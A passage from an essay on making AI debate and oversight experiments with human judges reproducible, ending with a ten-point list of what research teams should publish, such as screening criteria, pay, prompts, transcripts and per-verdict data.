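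These percentages do not carry over directly to debate studies. Rating a paragraph takes a minute, and many papers describe the whole procedure in a few lines, whereas the NYU team and Khan and colleagues wrote long appendices. But an oversight experiment also has more parts to describe, and one of them, the model, may become unavailable. Khan and colleagues follow good practice by listing the exact model versions they used and the dates they ran them. If a company withdraws one of those models, even a full description won't let researchers run the same debater again, and only the saved transcripts will remain.

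One proposed remedy is a standard form. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) is a long questionnaire that researchers fill in about an experiment, with questions on matters such as who the evaluators were, how the team recruited them and what training they had. A form like this helps with the most common reason for gaps in the record, which is that nobody thought to mention something. The questions suit experiments in which people rate text, so an oversight team would have to add its own about the knowledge gap, the advocates and the stopping rule. Any form will also miss details its designers didn't think to include.

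### What a new team should publish

Most of the gaps in the table are know-how that someone could have written down, and each item below would close at least one. Collecting this material during the experiment takes much less work than reconstructing it a year later.

1. **How the team found and screened judges.** A team that uses a contractor should agree in the contract that it may publish the screening questions, the pass mark and the number of people who failed. Bowman and colleagues have no such details. If the team grades written explanations, it should print a few examples at each grade, which Khan and colleagues did not.
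2. **The wage, any bonus and the usual length of a session.** The NYU group left out the rate and the coding team left out pay altogether. Pay may affect who applies and how patient they are, and Michael and colleagues suspected that effort was one reason judges stopped too soon.
3. **The exact words judges received.** This includes instructions, training questions and any later corrections. A correction shows what people misunderstood, so it is often more useful than the original instruction.
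4. **Everyone who started, including those the team removed.** Bowman and colleagues gave the scores of the two people they excluded, which lets readers see how much the exclusion mattered. Khan and colleagues gave only the number. With the scores of the nine people they dropped, readers could work out how accurate an unselected group would have been.
5. **A pilot log.** One line per pilot is enough, with the date, what changed, the number of sessions, the result and the decision. Khan and colleagues came close to this. Michael and colleagues described their lessons without figures, so readers can't tell whether a rule rests on three debates or thirty.
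6. **Every version of the prompts, with the reason for each change.** The coding team described its changes but not the wording. Another team can't avoid a dead end if it doesn't know what the failed prompt said.
7. **All the transcripts.** In the study by Khan and colleagues, the software generated a new transcript for each judge, even when two judges had the same question under the same protocol. When they pooled verdicts on a question, they therefore couldn't tell whether accuracy rose because different judges made different mistakes or because different debaters did. With the transcripts from the static sessions, another team could settle this by having new judges read the same ones.
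8. **One row for each verdict.** The row should have the date, an anonymous number for the judge, the question, the protocol, the side the consultant defended and the judge's probabilities after every round. This would settle whether NYU ran 154 or 155 human debates. It would also let readers separate the summer sessions from the earlier ones.
9. **What the team abandoned, and why.** The coding post is a good model here, since it covers the failed approaches and the untried ones.
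10. **The software, in an archive that keeps a fixed copy, and a recording of one session.** A picture of the screen doesn't show what happens when a judge presses a button or how long the next speech takes to appear. A few minutes of video would.

A team that wants to publish its transcripts has to plan for this before the first session. Bowman and colleagues told participants at the start that they might publish everything typed into the interface, and asked them to leave out personal information. Without such a notice, a team may have no right to release its transcripts. Published questions are also hard to reuse, because later judges can look them up and later models may train on them. A team that wants to reuse its questions could hold back some of the transcripts until its experiments are finished.

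The team should then test its documents by having someone from outside the project use them to run two or three sessions without help, while the team writes down every question that person asks. Each question points to something missing from the documents, and the team can add most of the answers in an afternoon. If the outsider has read everything and the sessions still go badly, the missing know-how probably takes practice to learn. The team could then offer newcomers a few supervised sessions, just as the laser builders learned by spending time with someone whose laser worked.
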